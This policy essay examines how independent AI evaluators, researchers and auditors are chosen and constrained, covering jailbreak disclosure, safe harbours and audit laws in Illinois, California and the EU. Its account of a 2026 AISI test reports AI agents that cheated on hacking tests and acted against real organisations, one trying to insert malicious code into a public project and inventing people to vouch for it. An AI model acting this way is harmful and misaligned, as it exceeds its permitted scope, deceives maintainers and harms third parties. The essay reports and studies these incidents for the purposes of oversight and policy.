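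By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It remains part of NIST.

### Testers who come from developers, or go to them

AISI needs people who understand the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers. AISI advertised that its first 30 or so technical staff included senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also leave government for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nobody has shown that she or any other tester went easy on a future employer, and the study of American bank examiners found no sign that state examiners did. But developers pay far more than governments do, so the temptation is probably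 stronger in AI than in banking.

Britain's Civil Service Code forbids officials to be influenced by improper pressure or the prospect of personal gain, and for up to two years after leaving, officials may need permission to take a new job. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and limits how they can lobby the government after they leave. These rules deal fairly well with shares and lobbying, but they do not stop a tester from joining a developer's technical staff or becoming too sympathetic to former colleagues.

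Keeping such people out also has drawbacks, as events at CAISI showed in 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to become its director. He lost the post after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration after refusing to relax its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

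Concern about those ties was legitimate, because someone who sells shares in a company can still have friends there. But the administration may also have been punishing a company it disliked, and the public evidence fits both explanations. In either case, CAISI's later directors know that they can lose the job if the White House thinks they are close to a developer it dislikes. That protects CAISI from capture by Anthropic but makes it more dependent on the White House.

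The best reply to the charge of capture is that technically able testers produce findings a captured institute would rather not publish. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. This was awkward for developers, and also for AISI, because cheating makes its results less reliable.

### AISI's tests reach the live internet

AISI caused a serious incident of its own later that month. Between 25 and 28 July, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to sneak malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer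 rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions had caused real harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. None of the agents broke out of a sealed environment. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs it had set up the task incorrectly. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

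AISI published an account of the incident within a week, admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access "quickly enough", and contacted those affected, including GitHub, the website that hosted the software project. Irregular was much less forthcoming about its own incidents that summer. Public bodies may find it easier to be frank because they have no customers to lose.

But almost everyone who has examined AISI's conduct works for AISI or another part of the British government. AISI investigated the incident itself and decided on the remedies. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October, and later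 that month it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, even if the reviewers were honest.

AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. METR has the skills to find mistakes that AISI missed, but it would be reviewing one of its backers, and AISI would have a say in what it examined. Anthropic and OpenAI have relevant knowledge too, but their models carried out the attacks, which gives them an interest in blaming AISI's test setup.

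AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose other eight members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network shares methods but does not inspect its members, although foreign institutes could in principle check the work of AISI and CAISI. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It explains how to choose and run tests that a computer can mark. It does not cover tests of AI agents, the kind that went wrong at AISI, and has no section on who should appoint or pay an evaluator.

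American agencies have since written rules that would fit the July runs better. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that on 16 October CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Under these practices, operators should let agents connect only to an approved list of addresses, have outside evaluators assess their controls, and tell the public about incidents as early as feasible. AISI met the disclosure standard in August but had clearly not restricted its agents' connections. The practices are voluntary, and no American agency can enforce them against a British institute.

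That leaves ministers and Parliament. Ministers can dismiss AISI's director or cut its budget, but they are also responsible for AISI and have little to gain from a scandal about it. Members of Parliament are more independent of AISI. De Zoete's letter about the missing models shows that a committee chair can get an explanation, and a committee could summon de Zoete to discuss the July runs in public. Its members would need expert help to question his account, and AISI's confidentiality promises to developers might keep some of the transcripts from them. The people the agents targeted have even less influence. If the maintainer who refused the code lives outside Britain, they have no member of Parliament to complain to.

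## Researchers who test without a contract

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. Academics, journalists and civil society groups do this without asking the company, so they choose their own questions and the company doesn't edit their drafts. They come closer than any other testers to working for the public, but the public didn't appoint them and can't dismiss them.

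In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, would start to output text from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI and gave it 90 days before they published. But a tester without a contract can still have an interest in the result. Carlini, for example, worked for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's rivals.

### Universities, editors and other overseers

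A university pays its researchers and can discipline them for misconduct. But it promotes them largely for publishing, and few administrators could tell a careful safety test from a careless one. The university's ethics board mainly protects people who take part in research. US federal rules require review for studies of human subjects, so a researcher who only prompts a model may never need approval, even if her results could help an attacker.

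Even when a board reviews a study, it may have little power over it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich revealed that they had tested how persuasive AI models were by having them argue with users of a Reddit forum, who thought they were talking to people. An ethics committee had advised the team to tell participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. The forum's users had no formal say over the study, but complaints from their moderators led the university to warn the lead researcher and the team to drop its plan to publish.

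Funders can refuse the next grant, but they usually see the findings when everyone else does. Some developers provide support, for example by letting researchers use their models for free. Peer reviewers are volunteers who seldom see the transcripts behind a paper, and researchers often post the paper online months before reviewers judge it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Carlini said his procedure for disclosing AI flaws was little more than writing a paper and uploading it.

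A journalist's editor can demand more evidence or drop the story, and the publisher may have to pay damages if a false claim harms a company's reputation. But publishers have their own dealings with developers. Some sell OpenAI the right to use their articles, and the New York Times is suing it. A civil society group answers to its board and donors, who probably share its worries and may not question an alarming result closely enough.

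Criminal law applies to all of these researchers and can punish them for the test itself. Producing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries whatever the motive, so a tester who proves that a model will make them may have committed an offence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found only one with guidance on such material.

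The best check on these researchers is that others can repeat their work. Anyone can put the same questions to the same released model, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's investigation there. This check stops working once the developer changes or withdraws the model, which developers often do.

### What developers can still do to them

The developer decides what researchers without a contract can test. They see the finished product with its filters on and have no access to unreleased models or incident records. Often they can't tell whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. The main exception is models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, because researchers can attack a copy on their own computers without risking an account ban.

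Users of other models have to accept terms of service. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that all restrict what users may ask for and forbid reverse engineering, with some qualifications. Companies aim these terms at criminals, but a safety test often consists of asking for what the terms forbid. The terms can also affect ordinary social science. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's terms on deceptive techniques leave psychologists unsure whether they may run experiments that deceive participants.

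Companies can enforce their terms by closing accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers have to trust its account. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

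A developer could also sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for unauthorised access to a computer, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. That policy doesn't bind companies, and it doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne noted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

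In October 2024 US officials refused to exempt research on AI bias and other harmful outputs from section 1201. They thought the companies' control over their own platforms, not the statute, caused most of the researchers' difficulties. The 2024 paper's examples support this view, because most of the legal threats it describes arose from social media research and conventional computer security. In its main AI example, OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking its model, but only after the Times had sued it.

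In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers also worry about losing the chance of a job at a company they test. The 2024 paper reports that uncertainty about punishment pushes people towards milder and less important tests. That finding comes from informal conversations among researchers who had tested anyway, so it leaves out anyone the risk had deterred altogether.

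### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two such promises voluntarily. The first four clauses below form the legal safe harbour, and the last four form the technical one, which protects researchers' accounts.

| The developer would | What this would change |
|---|---|
| Make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting round its protections | Removes one ground for a lawsuit |
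| Treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws | Removes the accusation of hacking |
| Waive any terms that forbid the research, for that research only | Lets a tester request prohibited content without breaking a contract |
| Make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action | Helps the defence, but can't prevent the case |
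| Not limit research for being against the company's interests | Rules out closing an account over an embarrassing result |
| Run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals | Makes it harder to admit only friendly researchers |
| Offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account | Gives the tester a way to challenge the decision |
| Restore accounts that it penalised for good-faith research | Ends the punishment, though the lost time is gone |

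In return, researchers would test only the systems covered and avoid harming users. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

Researchers' protection depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide this, so they could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings they disliked. Under the proposal, researchers would be judged by how they had behaved, and a court could make the final decision. Even then, a company can only promise not to sue. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and the proposal wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or internal records.

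The paper also surveyed the policies of seven companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered partial protection, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered none. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in detail how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users some justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

### Who has adopted protections since

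OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues still described the scope as ambiguous in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea of a safe harbour. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

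In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from their terms, and to support them if others take legal action. This resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement did not name any AI developer that had adopted it, although Anthropic is a customer.

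Developers have done more to receive reports than to protect the people who send them. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Both pay for jailbreaks that yield help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave test models themselves, and Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, works with many developers, so they would benefit from better terms, but their descriptions of company policy are easy to check.

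Anthropic's newest channel lets anyone report a hacking jailbreak for its model Fable 5 without signing an agreement. Researchers who use it may tell other affected companies, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic created the channel after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over the model's hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why there is an open channel for hacking but not for biological weapons.

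### One flaw in four models

Suppose a doctoral student finds a jailbreak that makes models from four companies give dangerous help with biological weapons. Three of the companies run their models on their own servers, and the fourth lets anyone download its model. None of the four has hired her, and in the United States the law doesn't generally require a bystander to warn people of a danger that someone else created. Her duties therefore come mostly from professional ethics.

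The researcher should contact all four developers on the same day, before signing anything. Telling one developer is easiest, but if she does so through a bounty programme, she may have promised not to tell the others, and only that developer's model would become safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether bounty agreements allow researchers to tell other developers.

If each company has a 2% chance of leaking the method, telling four companies instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 2% to about 8%. The added risk is probably worth accepting, since criminals may find the same jailbreak on their own. She must also fill in several different forms. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the number of fields ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 at the security organisation MITRE.

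Some developers may not reply. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A government body such as CAISI or AISI can help because it can repeat the test and has contacts inside the companies. California's emergency services office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone probably doesn't qualify. The student would also lack the whistleblower protection that the state gives developers' employees.

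| Who hears | What they can do | What she owes them |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Block the jailbreak in its own model | The full method and time to fix it, but no promise of permanent silence |
| All four developers | Three can block it; the fourth can protect only future versions | The same details on the same day, and the same deadline |
| A government tester | Repeat the test and press slow companies, though AISI and CAISI cannot order a fix | How serious it is, whom she has told and how they responded; the full method if the agency can store it safely |
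| The public | Avoid a product, or demand answers from companies and politicians | Which models were affected, how badly, what remains unfixed, and who paid for her work; not a method that still works |

A researcher who finds a flaw should normally tell the public last, but she should tell them even if the company would prefer she didn't. If the model is downloadable, copies already on people's computers will never receive a fix, so waiting the usual 90 days may not make it any safer to publish the method for exploiting the flaw. She can still report that the flaw exists and withhold the method indefinitely.

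In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a system that would spare her most of these decisions. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form with rules of good conduct, legal and technical safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every affected company and track each company's response. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when a centre at Carnegie Mellon University began taking reports of flaws and coordinating fixes among the affected companies.

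The form now exists as FLARE-AI, released in July 2026. It lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google staff advised on its design. But at the launch, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. Until more join, the student has to write to most companies herself.

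### Misuse, leaks and weak studies

Developers' main objection is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. In 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of several biologists who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their names, employers, topics and timetable in advance. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff could check whether the activity matched the registered plan. Universities could also vouch for their researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. This scheme would not have helped the biologists who hid their purpose. But a university can confirm a researcher's identity more easily than their intentions, so the scheme might help a dishonest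 scientist with a real post and a plausible plan.

The scheme could also exclude honest people. One of its tests is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, and Southen, the artist whose suspensions helped motivate the proposal, might well fail it. Universities that have to answer for misuse may also become cautious about whom they endorse. The paper acknowledges that the trade-offs need more evidence.

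Another worry is that researchers will publish dangerous details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a temporary embargo that would let companies keep prompts and harmful outputs secret, provided that researchers could inform governments and other affected developers at once, and describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Google has said that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, which would make any fixed deadline awkward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

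Outsiders' work also varies in quality, and a false alarm wastes the time of people who could be fixing real flaws. Developers told the designers of FLARE-AI that they need to know the exact version of a model and how the researcher accessed it, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name. A better form would make claims easier to check, but at present developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to play down serious flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade the reports instead, though the developers would fund its bounties.

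## Outside audits in law

Researchers without a contract can publish what they like but see only the finished product. Evaluators invited by the developer see more, but the developer can end their access. A law can give outsiders access that the developer isn't free to withdraw, and since 2024 the EU, Illinois and California have passed laws on outside examination of AI. Most of these laws still let the developer choose its examiner.

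### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that took in over $500 million the year before, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, each of them must hire an outsider every year "to perform an independent audit of compliance". A company that first meets these criteria after that date has 90 days to comply.

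The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act and doesn't have to test any model. That section requires the company to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run five safety tests before every launch, but runs only four. If the missing test is a material deviation, the auditor has to describe it and give the reason for it. But if the company had promised only three easy tests and run all three, the auditor could report full compliance, however dangerous the model was. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the use of outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, but largely lets the company decide what to promise on each.

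A company must show its auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents that it published with redactions. METR doesn't have this right at Anthropic. The company may make the auditors work on its premises, require them to keep what they learn confidential, and restrict their note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets but would make a back-check difficult, because an auditor who couldn't take notes would have few working papers to show.

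Under the Act, an auditor is independent if neither it nor the company it audits has a financial interest in the other and its fee doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. A shareholding surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether the joint business group that Accenture runs with Anthropic would. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants' standards restrict such relationships. But the company hiring an auditor will be the first to decide whether it is independent enough.

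The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the one the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Those platforms choose and pay their auditors too. But the EU sets time limits that Illinois does not. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

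The auditor delivers its report to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If officials ask to see the report, the company may redact the same kinds of information from their copy.

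The auditor therefore has no duty to warn the state, unlike a financial auditor under Section 10A. The Act also doesn't give the auditor the right to object publicly when a redaction goes too far, a right METR negotiated with Anthropic. A developer's secrecy terms could well forbid such an objection. The state may be most likely to hear about a misleading report from the developer's own safety staff, whom Illinois protects much as California's SB 53 does.

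The report must name everyone involved in the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. A company would struggle to justify redacting a conflict, because embarrassment isn't a permitted ground for redaction.

Under SB 315, the emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts, or for not correcting a false one. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, such as those for skipping the audit, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest companies covered, with annual revenue of about $500 million, take in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum for a first violation. These penalties all fall on developers. SB 315 sets no penalty for bad auditing and gives injured members of the public no new right to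 sue, though a careless auditor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under some other law.

The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. The governor's office called it the strongest AI accountability framework in the country. OpenAI also endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company may sincerely want such a law, but it also has less to fear from an auditor it can choose and replace the following year.

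### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The two legislators had amended their bills that summer to fit together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). SB 813 creates a mark of quality that auditors can apply for, and AB 1405 creates a register that some auditors will have to join.

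Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations" (the law is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An auditor may charge the company a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

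The agency must also work out when to suspend or end a designation, considering factors such as conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in audit reports. SB 813 contains no fines. Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

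No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. An early version of the bill offered developers a strong reason to take part. If a model injured someone after a private body approved by the attorney general had certified it, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption and later also dropped a proposed state commission on AI safety (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

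Dropping the presumption probably improved the bill. A certificate that helps developers defeat lawsuits is valuable to them whether or not the certifier was thorough, so they would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under SB 813 as enacted, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This weaker protection also gives developers less reason to commission an audit at all.

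AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The term means an audit, done on someone else's behalf, of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An academic who tests a chatbot for her own research therefore doesn't have to register. METR might have to register if a developer asked it to check compliance with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but probably not for an investigation like the one into the speed of Anthropic's research.

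CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules on independence, which go well beyond those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
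- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

The first rule would make it hard for Accenture to audit Anthropic while the two run a joint business group. The second would probably bar Goodfire from auditing an OpenAI training run that it had helped debug. The rules apply only to covered audits, so they wouldn't affect either company's current work.

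Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, auditors can apply for a job with the developer once they have signed the report, and start as soon as they get an offer. This gap is worrying because developers pay well, although a long ban might also have kept scarce experts out of auditing.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to meet independence rules and to staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills. It treats licensed accountants as meeting both requirements if they follow their own profession's standards, which include one on competence. The state Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have far more practice than AI evaluators in managing conflicts of interest, but their licence doesn't show that they can tell whether a model is dangerous.

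In its report to the client, the auditor must describe any deficiencies, say whether the client followed its own safety rules, and list important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish this report or send it to the state. If the company in the earlier example had skipped its fifth test in California, the auditor might have recorded this in a document that only the company would read. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, though, so a later investigator could find out what they knew.

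Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. Outsiders will rarely see enough to report, but the auditor's employees will, and the bill forbids the auditor to silence or punish them for reporting. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 itself sets no fine.

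Bauer-Kahan has described the main weakness of this system herself. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", and she asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Her law forbids many of the ties that could bias an auditor, but it still lets the developer decide whom to hire next time.

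Newsom gave a group of experts until November 2026 to recommend whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring developers to admit embedded evaluators would change more than SB 813 and AB 1405 together, since neither obliges a developer to let anyone in.

### The EU code and its exceptions

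The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or safety. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators. The commitment to use them comes from the code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

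Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, on top of their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. The developer must give them adequate time, information and access. The code makes two exceptions:

1. The developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable.
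2. It can go ahead without them if it has looked early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Under the first exception, a model does not need to be retested after a trivial update. But the developer makes the comparison, and an outsider might be most useful when the developer wrongly believes that nothing important has changed.

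The second could easily arise, because the specialist organisations have only a few hundred staff between them. A developer can also deter suitable evaluators. If it offers a low fee, four days of testing and a contract that forbids publication, the best may decline, and the developer can truthfully report that it found nobody suitable.

The EU's AI Office can look into such a case because signatories to the code must send it a report with each new model, explaining why they chose their external evaluators or why they used none. They attach the evaluators' own reports as far as confidentiality allows. Illinois officials will get the auditor's report only after the developer has redacted it, and California officials won't automatically get one. But the EU code is vague about evaluators' independence, and the AI Office was still consulting experts on it in June 2026.

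The code also covers testing after release. Developers promise some outside evaluators free access to the released model, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's chain of thought, if it has one. They promise not to sue these evaluators or close their accounts over the testing or the findings, as long as the evaluators behave responsibly. Developers normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for, with better access than they requested. However, it protects only evaluators the developer selects, using criteria that the developer writes and publishes.

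A signatory that ignores these commitments loses an accepted way of showing that it complies with the AI Act. It doesn't automatically break the law, but it would have to convince the Commission by other means, as Meta must.

### Examiners sent by the Commission

Article 92 of the AI Act takes the choice of examiner away from the developer. The process has several steps:

1. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, consults a board of member states' representatives. It can then evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists is one likely trigger.
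2. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work on its behalf. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including the competitors of the one under examination.
3. The Commission asks the developer for access to the model, which can extend to its source code. The request has to state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fine.
4. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

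If the experts find a serious problem, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, again under threat of a fine. It has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, which gives developers a much stronger reason to cooperate than the Illinois penalty does.

The independence rule will be hard to apply. A strict reading would exclude Apollo, which charges developers for evaluations, and perhaps METR, which depends on developers for free use of their models. Many of the remaining candidates would be academics, who may never have tested an unreleased model. The Commission could read the rule more loosely, but then it would have to explain why experts who hope a developer will invite them back count as independent of all developers.

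Article 92 also allows checks in particular cases but doesn't require regular ones. The experts must protect the developer's confidential information, and the article doesn't entitle them to publish, so the public would depend on the Commission to report their findings. Because the Act mainly governs models on the EU market, the Commission may also have trouble applying the article to a model that a developer uses only internally. The framework that Illinois requires, by contrast, must cover internal use.

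### Certifiers and their salaries

In the EU, certain biometric systems and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices can need approval before sale from a notified body, the kind of certifier that missed the fraud at PIP. General-purpose models do not need this approval in their own right.

Article 31 of the AI Act requires these certifiers to be independent of the company whose system they assess, of its competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the certifiers nor their assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that conflicts with their independent judgement. Certifiers must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

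Article 31 requires impartiality throughout a certifier's organisation, which should rule out paying assessors according to their results. The EU's general template for product laws, adopted in 2008, explicitly states that the pay of a certifier's managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results.

But the inspector's employer may still lose the client. The older directive that governed TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP contained a similar rule on inspectors' pay, and the inspectors still overlooked the missing gel purchases. Such a rule removes one reason to be lenient, but it doesn't address carelessness or the certifier's interest in keeping its customers.

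Companies can usually choose any notified body designated for the task, but the AI Act makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. If such a system needs outside approval, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. So EU legislators were willing to take the choice away from companies when the product would help the state exercise power over people.

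### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page accord's four promises at length. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

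The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". In one respect this is a better question than the one in Illinois, because a company can follow its published framework exactly and still fail to notice an escaping AI agent. But the accord doesn't define independence, set how often the assessment should happen, or require anyone outside the company to see the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help decide how their own auditors judge them.

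The accord's board committee resembles a listed company's audit committee, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires to appoint the auditor. The accord's committee is responsible for receiving reports and seeing that the company fixes problems, but the accord doesn't specify who hires the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can legally enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. A regulator might in principle treat a broken public promise as misleading to customers, but it would first have to show what the signatories had promised, which would be difficult with wording this loose.

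The accord may still matter. Meta, which turned down the EU code, has now publicly accepted that outsiders should check its controls, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors in November. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its promises into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so without changing them, federal law would require every developer to have an outside auditor but let the developer choose which one.

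### Why the developer's choice matters

Letting developers choose their auditors has practical advantages. The Illinois agency that will receive the audit reports deals mainly with emergencies such as floods and has no obvious expertise in choosing AI specialists. Developers also have to trust the people who read their secrets. If developers hire and pay auditors directly, legislators don't have to set up a fund or an appointing body. Illinois charges large developers a levy, but it covers the state's costs of running the Act and doesn't pay the auditors.

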